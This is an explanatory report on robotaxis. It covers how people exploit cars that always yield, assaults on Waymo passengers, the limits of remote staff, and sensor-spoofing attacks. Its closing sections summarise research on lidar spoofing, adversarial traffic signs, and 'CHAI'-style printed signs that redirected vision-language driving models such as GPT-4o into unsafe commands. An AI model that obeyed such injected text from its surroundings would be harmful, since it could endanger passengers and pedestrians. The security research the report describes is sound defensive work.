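About 85% of participants bullied the car at least once. All 16 who did so in the control group did it again, but 14 of the 31 in the punishment group stopped after the first time. A difference this large between the groups would arise by chance less than twice in a thousand times. Most of the other 17 in the punishment group stopped after a few more rounds. One participant wrote that a single punishment was enough to show that any gain was "quickly lost in the next round".

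This is good evidence that a delayed penalty can change behaviour when the only motive is a few cents. It cannot show how much the horn contributed, because only the punishment group heard it. Cooper and his colleagues acknowledge this, though the exit survey led them to believe the penalty mattered more. They also say future work should examine how such a strategy would interact with a real car's fixed safety features. Computation is another obstacle, since a game with only 16 arrangements of the two cars needed a tree of 2.6 million positions.

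The problem is harder on city streets. In the game, the same person met the same car 20 times in a row. A driver who bullies a robotaxi in San Francisco may never see that car again, so the fleet would have to recognise the driver and share the record with its other cars. A robotaxi that blocked a real road for 18 seconds would also delay everyone behind the bully.

### How people treat automated cars

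The clearest recent test is a virtual-reality experiment. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analysed how 50 licensed drivers from New York City behaved at a simulated junction. An automated car matched each driver's speed so that both arrived at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded, another never did, and a third, trained on encounters between human drivers, decided case by case whether to yield.

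The researchers wanted to model how people accelerate and brake, but they also counted who crossed first. The percentages below, calculated from those counts, show how often the human driver crossed first.

| Who had the right of way | Car always yields | Car behaves like a human driver | Car never yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automated car | 72% (54 of 75) | 45% (34 of 75) | 4% (3 of 71) |
| The human driver | 81% (61 of 75) | 69% (52 of 75) | 5% (4 of 74) |
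| Unclear | 73% (36 of 49) | 60% (30 of 50) | 6% (3 of 50) |

The first row, which matters most, shows that when the automated car had the right of way, drivers went ahead of the always-yielding version far more often than of the human-like one. This fits the models but does not prove bullying, since a driver may simply go because the car is waiting. Even the always-yielding car went first in about a quarter of the trials, so plenty of drivers hesitated or were polite.

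Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, ran the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle. They asked 27 people to cross in front of a small self-driving car 20 times each. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to take small steps from tile to tile. A person on board could cut the power at any time.

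People became more likely to give way as they got closer, much as the model predicts. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, but this figure is a poor measure of how assertive people are, because the experimenter kept moving the car's starting point to make the contests evenly matched.

The fitted model estimates that people treated a collision as being as bad as losing 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would have expected something like millions of seconds for a real collision. The car was very slow, and the participants knew that someone could stop it. The estimate may also reflect the discomfort of a near miss. In earlier virtual-reality experiments, by contrast, people avoided collisions almost regardless of the delay, according to Camara and Fox.

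Three participants forced an emergency stop. They later said they had been deliberately testing the safety operator and would not have been so aggressive without one. The guarantee that the car would stop encouraged them to act more aggressively.

The best data from real roads come from recordings made by Waymo's own cars. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) found 706 cases of a driver cutting in ahead of a Waymo and 3,172 of a driver cutting in ahead of a nearby human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of the human-driven cars. The difference remained when the researchers compared cases at similar speeds.

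Drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo left less than 10 metres in 68% of cases, compared with 52% for other cars. But they left less than 5 metres in 9% of cases, compared with 14% for other cars. If drivers felt free to do whatever they liked to a robotaxi, gaps under 5 metres should have been more common too.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, or may have learned, without thinking about it, that it brakes reliably and needs less room. The researchers see support for exploitation in the larger speed difference between the two vehicles. This seems doubtful, because the typical driver who cut in was about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap was growing, and a driver who is pulling away can safely leave less room. The researchers acknowledge that the Waymo's long following distance may also affect how people merge, and they could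 not observe anyone's intent.

A second analysis of Waymo's recordings gives a milder picture. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, examined 7,636 lane changes and estimated what each driver stood to gain by cooperating or pushing ahead. They found a conflict between individual and shared interest in about 4% of cases for the vehicle changing lane and 11% for the vehicle behind it. Games of chicken were rare. In their simulations, cooperation grew as drivers met repeatedly, whatever the share of automated cars. They warn that their aim was to develop a method and that the dataset contains inaccuracies. The warning about the data applies equally to the cut-in study.

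Neither analysis shows whether drivers recognised the Waymo as automated. That probably matters, because in field experiments by Zhao and colleagues, cited by Chung and colleagues, drivers responded differently to automated cars only when they could tell by sight that the cars were automated.

The results for pedestrians conflict. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how people cross in front of automated trucks, summarises earlier work. In an Australian questionnaire, 493 people reported a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones. But when Dommes and colleagues (2021) put 60 people into virtual traffic, the participants hesitated in front of automated cars and took longer to cross. However, they accepted shorter gaps when an automated car gave way in the near lane while an ordinary car approached in the far one. The yielding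 car may have led them to cross in front of a vehicle that might not stop.

Together, these studies support the models' prediction that people take more space when they expect a car to yield, but not the stronger prediction that everyone will do so every time. Many people remain cautious or courteous, and some do not trust the car enough to try.

### Making the car harder to push around

The obvious remedy is to drive more assertively, and the simulator's human-like car is a more realistic model for this than the car that never yielded. When the human-like car had the right of way, it went first in 55% of trials, compared with 28% for the car that always yielded. The car that never yielded went first about 95% of the time, but it did so even when the human driver had the right of way, which no company could defend on a public road.

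Assertive driving has side effects. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some drivers described the automated cars they met as aggressive or reckless, and one reported overtaking to get away from the cars' changes of speed. Too much caution may also make the problem worse. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars allow at least 2 metres more room for cut-ins, but a longer gap is easier to cut into. They also ask whether such cars should behave a little less predictably.

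Creeping towards a pedestrian is different, because the person risks injury. Camara and Fox suggest relying on discomfort instead of danger. They cite the anthropologist Edward Hall, who put people's personal zone at 0.45 to 1.2 metres. A car that kept the 50-centimetre margin from the earlier example could still stop inside that zone. Whether it may use a person's discomfort is a separate moral and legal question. The discomfort may fade once people learn that the car always stops.

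A horn or a spoken warning is cheaper and safer, but there is little evidence that either works. The bridge game combined the horn with a penalty, and none of these experiments tested a spoken warning. Camara and Fox also mention reports that jaywalkers in China were shown on public screens in Shenzhen and sprayed with water in Hubei. Shenzhen reportedly also tried using face recognition to send fines. Face recognition would solve the problem of finding the same person again, but in Europe, using it this way would run into rules on consent to the processing of personal data.

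A delayed penalty adds another term to the pedestrian's sum. If she expects a penalty $F$ with probability $r$, she gains by stepping out only when

$$b > qH + rF$$

Suppose an impatient pedestrian is sure the car will stop, so $q$ is practically zero. A 1% chance of a $50 fine costs her $0.50 on average, five times what she gains by not waiting, so a small and unlikely penalty is enough to deter her.

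Suppose a man steps out because he wants a confrontation, and that the confrontation is worth $20 to him. The same fine would outweigh this benefit only if his chance of receiving it exceeded 40%. Some penalties may increase $b$. If the car sounds its horn, he knows he has got a reaction, and the noise attracts onlookers. He may also want to be recorded. In the bridge game the penalty was delay, but a protester who came to hold up the car loses nothing when it stays stopped.

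Prosecution may still deter some of these people, but being recorded does not deter all of them. People in Denver kept throwing eggs at the cars even though the cars have cameras on every side.

Creeping forward is least likely to work on someone who wants a confrontation. An impatient pedestrian moves aside because the space isn't worth the risk or discomfort, but this person may stand still to see what the car does next. The car must then either touch him or stop, and stopping shows him and anyone watching that the threat was empty.

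## What protects passengers during an attack?

Locked doors and strong glass are the main protection for a robotaxi's passengers. Support staff can talk to passengers and call the police, but Waymo's staff have refused to direct a car away while someone stood close to it. In every attack described below whose ending is known, the passengers got away because the attackers left.

### Four attacks in San Francisco

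On 30 September 2024 Amina Green, a technologist and writer, posted a video of two men blocking her Waymo on Mission Street. She told the public broadcaster KQED that one of them stood in front of the car at a red light, left, and came back with the other. They demanded her phone number while she told them to get out of the way. The car waited, and its screen displayed a message that help would come shortly. The men moved after a few minutes, but the car stayed where it was, so she pressed the in-car support button. The staff, who seemed to know about the problem already, asked if she was all right. The car set off, and she declined their offer to involve the police.

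Later that autumn a rider filmed a man with a knife at Market and Sanchez streets. The exact date is unclear, but the video appeared on Reddit some time after Green's, according to Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*. While the car was stopped at a light, the man pawed at the passenger door handle, muttering, and knocked on the window. When the rider yelled at him to go away, he pulled out the knife, waved it briefly, shrugged and walked off. The article mentions no action by support staff or police, who may not have had time to respond.

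In January 2026, a man crossed the road in front of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers, then doubled back and began to scream, Griffith reports. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car, and shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. The car stayed where it was. The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo's staff stayed on the phone and told them they would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began to cheer the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to drive off. Police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supports Fulop's account.

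At about 3:30 a.m. on 9 May 2026, Sherman Watson was alone in the front passenger seat of a Waymo, waiting at a light at Pierce and Lombard streets. A hooded man strode towards the car and grabbed its front bumper, and the car did not move. A second man joined him, and they took turns hitting the windscreen with stick-like objects until a web of cracks formed in front of Watson's face. The most detailed summary of his account is World Journal's Chinese-language article *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, which draws on the San Francisco Chronicle.

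A voice then came over the intercom. A remote worker had noticed that the car was not moving and decided to call the police. Watson asked when the police would arrive, but the staff did not know. He asked the staff to move the car, but they refused because something was blocking it. One attacker then swung a heavy object at the side window. Watson dialled 911 on his own phone and kept pleading over the intercom.

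The attack lasted about ten minutes, according to Barmann, and Watson could not sound the horn. He reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*. None of these three accounts gives the time the police arrived or explains why the men stopped.

These accounts come mostly from the passengers themselves, who have little reason to publicize an uneventful encounter with a stranger. But in the autumn of 2024, Gazetteer SF looked for a robotaxi passenger who had suffered a violent assault or robbery and could not find one. A serious injury would probably have made the news. The record since then includes Watson's possible minor cut, though he could easily have been hurt much more seriously.

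### A passenger who felt safer without a driver

In May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author and speaker, in Los Angeles and forced it to stop. They banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. After about five minutes they gave up and rode away, and Sorman-Nilsson came away reassured.

He gave Griffith three reasons for feeling safe. A human driver could have panicked and made things worse, or might have made him hand over his wallet to the thieves. He also knew the car's outside cameras were recording the men.

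The first two reasons are sensible guesses about a hypothetical driver. Robbers can threaten a driver until he unlocks the doors, but threats won't make a robotaxi unlock them. A driver surrounded by five men would have had no obvious way out either, unless he was willing to hit one of them. But Fulop's attacker was alone and crossed the road before turning back, so a taxi driver might well have driven away by then.

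For some passengers, removing the driver takes away a threat as well as a protector. Green felt like "a sitting duck" during the incident, but she still preferred Waymo to ride-hailing services, where drivers had watched YouTube at the wheel or made her uncomfortable.

Passengers' fear also seems to depend on what the attacker wants. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) describes a man in Denver who traps Waymo cars behind traffic cones, throws eggs at them and leaves. Jeff Hunley, a passenger during one of these attacks, was "more shocked than scared" and did not think the man had noticed him, Attack of the Fanboy reports. Fulop and Watson, by contrast, thought the people outside might kill them.

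### Locks, glass and whether to get out

The door locks have a good record so far. Fulop's attacker tried the doors, the man with the knife tried a handle, and the men in Los Angeles demanded that Sorman-Nilsson let them in, but none of them got inside.

A lock can also work against a passenger. Gazetteer SF describes another San Francisco video in which men jumped on and off a stopped Waymo. According to the bystander who filmed it, the women inside got out in response and the car locked behind them, leaving them on the street with the men they wanted to avoid.

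A car's windows are weaker than its locks, and attackers target them. Fulop believed his attacker would have broken through by hitting one window repeatedly instead of alternating between windows. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* casts some doubt on this because car windows are fairly tough, but says a determined person can break one. In August 2025, a man allegedly stomped about five times on the windscreen of a Waymo carrying a passenger, then jumped on it with both feet and caved it in, according to the San Francisco District Attorney.

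Watson's side window was laminated, which means that a plastic layer holds the two sheets of glass together when they crack. Lamination delays an attacker, but the window can still break, and even glass that holds can shed splinters. The crowd that burned the empty Waymo in Chinatown in 2024 easily got a firework inside.

ABC7 News reported in *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* that someone tried to cover the sensors of a Waymo carrying Robert Moreno and his partner on a rainy night. Moreno tapped the support button, and staff spoke to the couple. The person walked away some minutes later. Waymo afterwards emailed the couple that "when a pedestrian attacks the vehicle, we advise riders to remain inside the vehicle". Moreno pointed out that they could have run away if they had been on foot, but had no control in the car.

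For a lone attacker without a serious weapon, the advice to stay inside is probably right. To leave, a passenger has to open the only barrier that is working, and Fulop did not think it was safe to run while the man was trying the doors. But if someone sets the car on fire or throws something burning inside, staying becomes the most dangerous choice. The safety standard UL 4600 has requirements on exit, but during an attack the passenger must decide for herself when to leave, possibly while staff on the intercom are telling her to stay.

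Waymo's software does not let a rider move to the driver's seat and take over driving during an incident, even if the car has a steering wheel.

### What the cameras are good for

Cameras can help police identify an attacker afterwards, and some attackers may leave when they realise the car is filming them. Sorman-Nilsson took comfort from this, although his account doesn't show that the cameras made the men leave. The men who attacked Watson carried on for about ten minutes.

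Passengers also cannot count on getting the car's recording of an attack. Watson asked Waymo for the footage of his, and the company refused, saying he had not given a proper legal justification. According to Barmann, San Francisco police classified the attack as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. If that is right, police access to the best evidence of a threat to a passenger's life depends on whether a company wants to pursue damage to its property. Green, Hunley and the rider who met the man with the knife had recordings because they used their own phones.

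Waymo's staff can also act on what happens inside the car. *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company called the police after it noticed two passengers handling an assault rifle during a ride. So staff do not always need a passenger to raise the alarm. In Watson's case, too, a worker called the police before he asked. But staff may not notice a problem early. By the time the worker spoke to Watson, the men had already broken the windscreen.

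### Three ways to call for help

In instructions quoted by Gazetteer SF, Waymo tells passengers in immediate danger to call 911 from their own phones or press the emergency button in the app, which alerts support staff to contact the police. Waymo reserves rider support for minor problems. Passengers can reach it through the app or a button in the car.

The emergency button puts another person between the passenger and the dispatcher. This may help a passenger who can't speak or doesn't know where she is, since the company can locate its car. Otherwise a direct call is probably better, because she can describe the weapon and answer the dispatcher's questions herself. A call from her own phone also doesn't depend on the car's data link.

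All three routes depend on how quickly officers can get there. They reached Fulop only after the attack had lasted six minutes and the car had left, and support staff could not tell Watson when officers would arrive. Calling the police is still worthwhile because nobody knows at the start how long an attack will last.

Rider support staff helped by staying on the line with Fulop, calling the police for Watson, and checking on Green during the trip and again hours later. Green's car started moving around the time they spoke to her, but it is unclear from her account whether they restarted it. Waymo told KQED that its agents are available around the clock to guide riders and coordinate with the police. Its roadside staff can collect a stuck car, but they have to travel to it, and guarding passengers is not their job.

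What support could not give Fulop or Watson was the one thing they asked for, which was to get the car moving.

### Advising a car and driving it

Delay matters less for remote assistance than for remote driving. If advice arrives late, the car loses time, but its onboard software still steers and brakes, and it can check the advice against current sensor data. A remote driver steers and brakes through the data link, so the longer the delay, the farther the car travels before it responds.

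Suppose someone steps in front of a car that a remote driver is controlling. If nothing on board brakes first, the car travels

$$d = v\,(2L + r)$$

before its brakes respond, where

- $d$ is the distance travelled;
- $v$ is the car's speed;
- $L$ is the delay in one direction, which counts twice because the picture has to go out and the command has to come back;
- $r$ is the remote driver's reaction time.

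At 10 miles per hour (about 4.5 m/s), with a delay of 150 milliseconds each way and a reaction time of one second, the car travels 5.8 metres before a remote operator's command reaches it. The link delay accounts for 1.3 metres of that. At 2 miles per hour the car travels about 1.2 metres, which is still more than the gap between a car and a man punching its windows.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that defines how long a delay makes remote advice dangerous. The companies' answers to the senator and Waymo's blog post allow a rough comparison.

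| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What remote staff may do** | Advise; a US team may prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane | Advise; as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Advise |
| **One-way delay** | Median of about 150 ms from the US and 250 ms from abroad | Not disclosed | 333 ms at worst |
| **Advice that is out of date or unsafe** | The car can reject it | The car would ignore it, according to the company | The car would not act on it, according to the company |

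Baidu, which runs robotaxis in China, was not among the seven companies that the senator questioned.

A quarter-second delay in the connection between the car and a remote agent hardly matters to a passenger when an attack lasts six minutes. The agent takes far longer than a quarter of a second to understand the scene. Waymo's agents answer ordinary driving questions in seconds on average, but working out whether a man beside the car has a foot near a wheel may take longer, and the answer can change while the agent is looking.

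Losing the connection is a bigger problem. The car usually responds by entering a minimal risk condition at the side of the road, which is reasonable for a traffic problem but doesn't help when an attacker has already stopped the car. The passenger may also lose the intercom if it uses the same link. If a remote driver lost the connection halfway through an escape, the car would stop a few metres further on, perhaps with the attacker running after it.

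Tesla comes closest to offering what Fulop wanted. Its remote staff can step in when a passenger asks for help, but they can take control only if the car is moving at about 2 miles per hour or less and the automated driving system grants them access, according to Independent en Español's *Tesla reconoció que, en “raras ocasiones”, sus robotaxis pueden ser manejados*. A blocked car would meet the speed condition.

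Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes a letter in which Tesla says remote control lets it "promptly move a vehicle that may be in a compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a company employee. An attack might count as such a position, but the published quotations do not mention attackers, or what the software does if the remote driver steers towards one. It would therefore be premature to call Tesla's passengers better protected.

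### Why Waymo would not move the car

Griffith does not report why Waymo refused to direct Fulop's car away while someone stood nearby, but the limits on Waymo's remote staff explain much of the refusal. The car should reject any path they suggest that would make it touch a person, and their tool for prompting a stopped car forward is meant only for clearing a traffic lane.

There is also a good safety reason for the refusal. Fulop's attacker was punching the windows and trying to lift the car, so pulling away could have knocked him over or run over his foot. An agent watching by video might have misjudged where he was as he moved.

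Remote staff make mistakes, and the car does not always catch them. All seven companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Yet the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The car's sensors should be better at detecting a man beside the door than at interpreting a bus driver's sign, but the case is a reason not to count on the software to catch every mistake a hurried agent makes.

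Still, refusing to move whenever someone is nearby looks broader than necessary. It treats a man in front of the bumper and a man at the rear window alike, although the road ahead may be clear in the second case. A trained person who could see all around the car could watch for such a gap and have the car leave a few seconds sooner, or reverse if the road behind was empty. Fulop's car did leave by itself once the man had wandered off, so it could use a large enough gap, but the required size is not public. Whether the car may leave when the gap is too small to be safe for the attacker is a separate moral and legal question.

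The best chance to escape often comes before anyone touches the car. While the car was waiting at a red light, Watson saw a man walking towards him across an empty junction and sensed trouble. A human driver with the same suspicion might have locked the doors and driven away, but Watson had no way to make the car respond.

### The captain of the ship

After the knife video, Philip Koopman told Gazetteer SF that human drivers "don't just drive". They are also the captain of the ship, he said, and responsible for whatever happens to it. He asked who must take over the captain's other duties when a company replaces the driver with a computer that can only navigate traffic.

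At Waymo, several people share the duties a driver would have during an attack. Support staff reassure the passengers and call the police, a roadside team retrieves the car, and the passenger decides whether to get out. But nobody clearly has the duty to notice that a situation is becoming dangerous and drive away while the car still can. In a similar argument about Fulop's ride, The Autopian says that driving is one of the ways people deal with each other in a city, and that a machine that handles only the mechanics will miss much of what a driver does.

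Koopman doubts that giving call-centre workers control of the car would protect passengers during an attack, because a randomly chosen worker would probably need more time to understand the danger than the passenger has. He suggests that a small, highly skilled team of crisis specialists with full control of the car in an emergency might do better, though the industry is not ready to decide who would be responsible for their actions.

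His worry about time fits the knife incident, which was over in moments, but it fits the other cases less well. The attack on Fulop lasted six minutes and the one on Watson about ten, long enough for a specialist to join the call and study the camera feeds. A specialist would have been most useful to Fulop, whose attacker kept moving around. In Watson's case, one man was holding the front bumper and another was at the side. A specialist could perhaps have tried reversing, but would otherwise have faced the same choice between waiting and risking an injury.

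Waymo did not answer Gazetteer SF's questions or respond to Koopman there. In statements to other outlets, it called such incidents "exceedingly rare" after Green's video and said it was providing about 100,000 rides a week. A spokesperson used similar words about Fulop's ride.

The attacks may well be rare, which affects how much a company should spend on the problem and helps a rider decide whether to book a trip. But rarity does not settle who should act during an attack. Koopman also argues that the problem grows with the fleet. Waymo's weekly rides roughly quadrupled between autumn 2024 and February 2026, so at the same rate per ride there would be about four times as many attacks.

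Waymo has a stronger argument in its crash record. According to Griffith, the company's data show 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the average human driver would have over the same distance in the same cities. If that figure is right, a passenger could be safer overall in a Waymo even if a human driver would handle an attack better. But the figure covers crashes, so it doesn't measure how much risk attacks add or how well the company has planned for them.

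California requires robotaxi companies to file a Passenger Safety Plan, which could include a plan for attacks. Green suggested routing cars away from parts of San Francisco where more people are in the street, such as the Tenderloin. That might prevent some incidents, but it would worsen service for the people who live there. It would not have helped Watson, who was attacked on an almost deserted street in the Marina. Green told 404 Media, in *Men Harassed a Woman in a Driverless Waymo*, that she expects the "Human Factor" to be harder to solve than anything else about the cars. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy of not intervening when someone threatens its riders.

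## Can false signals or false instructions deceive the car?

False signals can deceive a self-driving car in experiments. Researchers have hidden a pedestrian from a lidar on a car moving at 60 km/h, and have made a research vehicle drive into an inflatable dummy. Published attacks on traffic signs mostly failed when a team tried them on ordinary consumer cars, and none of the tests described below used a robotaxi in service. False instructions take less skill, because a robotaxi has to follow a police officer's hand signals, which anyone can imitate.

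### How each sensor measures the road

A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times the reflections, as *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains. The speed of light is constant, so the delay gives the distance:

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the object, $c$ is the speed of light (about 300 million metres per second) and $t$ is the time between the pulse and its echo. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo from a pedestrian 20 metres away takes about 133 nanoseconds, or billionths of a second. Each echo becomes a point in a three-dimensional "point cloud", in which software looks for people and vehicles. But the receiver can also pick up somebody else's laser light. If a false echo replaces the real one and arrives 100 nanoseconds earlier, the point appears 15 metres too close.

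A camera records the colour and brightness of the light from each direction. It is the only one of these sensors that can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. But a single image does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it, for instance from how large an object looks. An attacker can change what is in front of the camera without tampering with the camera itself.

Radar times echoes too, but it uses radio waves. It also measures the shift in the echo's frequency, which shows how fast an object is approaching or receding. A false radio echo can therefore produce a wrong distance, a wrong speed or both. Radar works well in fog and darkness but shows shapes in less detail than lidar.

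In satellite positioning, each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. It needs at least four satellites, because it has to solve for three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A timing error of one microsecond shifts a measured distance by 300 metres. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, mentions that a false satellite signal drew a yacht off its planned route in 2013.

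A robotaxi can check its position by comparing its lidar scans with a detailed map of the street, whereas a yacht at sea has few landmarks to check against. This makes the robotaxi less dependent on satellite positioning but more dependent on lidar.

### What a false reading does to the driving decision

If the perception system reports an object that isn't there, the planner acts on that report much as it would for the man with the hammer. It finds no free path and brakes. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes a low-cost experiment in which false lidar signals made a vehicle's control unit register a large object ahead and start emergency braking. Such braking could hurt passengers and anyone following too closely. If the false object stays in place, the car remains stopped.

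Hiding a real object is more dangerous than creating a false one, because the car will not slow down for an object missing from its data. It is also harder, because the attacker has to keep the object out of the data until the car is too close to stop, whereas a false object may need to appear for only a moment. *SoK* (2025), a review of how sensor attacks affect the car, describes how hiding an object can lead to a collision. The conditions for this include a highly continuous attack, a target close to the car, and software that relies mainly on lidar.

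A car with a false position drives as if it were somewhere else. It might turn before the junction, or look for a traffic light in the wrong part of the camera image. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports tests on real ground vehicles in which lidar attacks caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three popular methods of locating a car. A follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), presents a version meant to work in any surroundings. An error of 4 metres could put a car on the pavement or in the oncoming lane, but only if no other system on board overrides it, and a robotaxi's cameras should still show the kerb.

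### Hiding a pedestrian at 60 km/h

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier physical tests in which researchers deceived lidars, none involving a target faster than 5 km/h or a distance of more than 15 metres. Their own study, which they presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2025, far exceeded both the speed and the distance.

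The researchers rented a private road and drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood 2 metres to the side of the lane for safety. They attacked the lidar from the roadside at distances of up to 110 metres, with the car travelling at six speeds between 10 and 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The lidars they tested included an ordinary recent model and one with pulse fingerprinting, a feature that checks whether a returning pulse is the lidar's own.

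The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian. The figures with an attack are for 60 km/h, and those without an attack are derived from the reported detection rates.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Ordinary lidar, attacked | Ordinary lidar, no attack | Fingerprinting lidar, attacked | Fingerprinting lidar, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
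| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

The result for the ordinary lidar is alarming. Sato and colleagues give the braking distance from 60 km/h as 20 metres, excluding reaction time. If a car at that speed first detected a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in its lane and took half a second to respond, it would hit the person at about 39 km/h.

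The result for the fingerprinting lidar is less clear. The attack worked very well beyond 40 metres, but between 20 and 30 metres the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack. At that range, the test mostly shows that detection was already poor.

The 60 km/h runs measured only what the software detected. To test how an automated car would react, the researchers attacked a research vehicle that Autoware was driving, at much lower speeds. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. Under attack, at up to 5 km/h, it failed to detect the dummy and drove into it. In another test, the team created a false wall in front of the vehicle while it was travelling at 15 km/h. The vehicle stopped and did not move again until the attack ended.

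No single test therefore shows an automated car failing to brake at high speed, although Sato and colleagues think an attack could very likely cause this. They see no major technical obstacle to an attack on a public road, but concede that their equipment is expensive. They assumed a straight, flat road and knew the lidar's height in advance. They also acknowledge that robotaxi companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. They warned several developers before publishing. The study shows that an attacker can reach and corrupt one sensor on a fast car, but only a test on a robotaxi could show whether its other sensors would still make it brake.

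### Why a trick that fools software can fail on a car

Since at least 2017, researchers have altered traffic signs so that recognition software misses or misreads them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial system. Most other attacks worked on academic software, and it was unclear how many would work on cars sold to the public.

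Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which also appeared at NDSS 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent models from best-selling brands and tried three published attacks that hide a sign from the software, each in two versions. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph limits (one could do both), which made 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version. The team ran each combination three times at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

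Twenty-eight of the combinations never worked. The other two hid the stop sign every time, both on the same car, so an attack that always works on one popular car can fail completely on another. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason. After detecting a sign for a single second, three of the four cars kept it in memory for at least a minute after it had gone, until they had driven past the spot. An attacker therefore has to succeed only once to make such a car register a fake sign, whereas hiding a real one requires success at every moment when the car could detect it.

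Suppose the car gets $n$ separate looks at a sign and the attack works on each look with probability $p$. If the looks are independent, then

$$P(\text{hide a real sign}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{show a false sign}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With ten looks and a 90% success rate on each, an attack hides a sign only 35% of the time, but a false sign almost always registers. With a 50% success rate, the attack hides the sign 0.1% of the time and a false sign registers 99.9% of the time. Real looks are not independent, since a sign that fools the software in one frame will often fool it in the next, so the true gap should be smaller, though it is still large enough to matter. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with claimed success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

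Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it was never fooled and the car that missed the stop sign had it. The attackers also had to design their signs using publicly available software and hope the signs would work on each company's own software, which differs in ways outsiders can't see.

### Signs that give orders

Some newer driving software includes a large vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. Developers hope the model can apply something like common sense to situations too rare to appear in training data. The model can also read, so an attacker could try to give it orders in plain language.

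In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in road images given to DriveLM, a research system in which a model answers a chain of questions about the scene, including what the car should do. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the system gave the answer the attacker wanted in 82% of images that the researchers had not used to design the signs, compared with 2% without a sign. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the figures were 51% with a sign and 33% without, so the sign made much less difference.

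The team then printed signs and tested them on a small robot car whose path was blocked by a second one, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 88% to 93% of cases with a sign and 4% without, and InternVL did so in 42% to 54% with a sign and 17% without. One of GPT-4o's written explanations included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by the sign as a reason to proceed. Burbano and colleagues think the attack carried over to new images better with GPT-4o because it is better at recognising text, which would mean that a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

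These figures are weak evidence of how a robotaxi would behave. The researchers used general-purpose models from 2024, not models a company had trained for driving, and newer ones may respond differently. Simple signs sometimes failed, so the team searched for versions that worked. To do the same, an attacker would have to query the model beforehand and know its instructions, which would be difficult with a company's private software. A separate collision check, like the one in an ordinary planner, should also block a command to drive into something, though not necessarily a command to make a wrong turn.

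The software cannot ignore all writing, because it has to obey real signs. A model may be unable to tell which words are meant to guide it, a problem that *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) calls "trust boundary confusion". The study's driving examples include an irrelevant parking sign and a malicious sign that lures a car off a cliff. Burbano and colleagues suggest filters that look for commands in images, training models to disregard such commands, and defences with mathematical guarantees, but leave testing to future work.

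### How a car can catch a false signal

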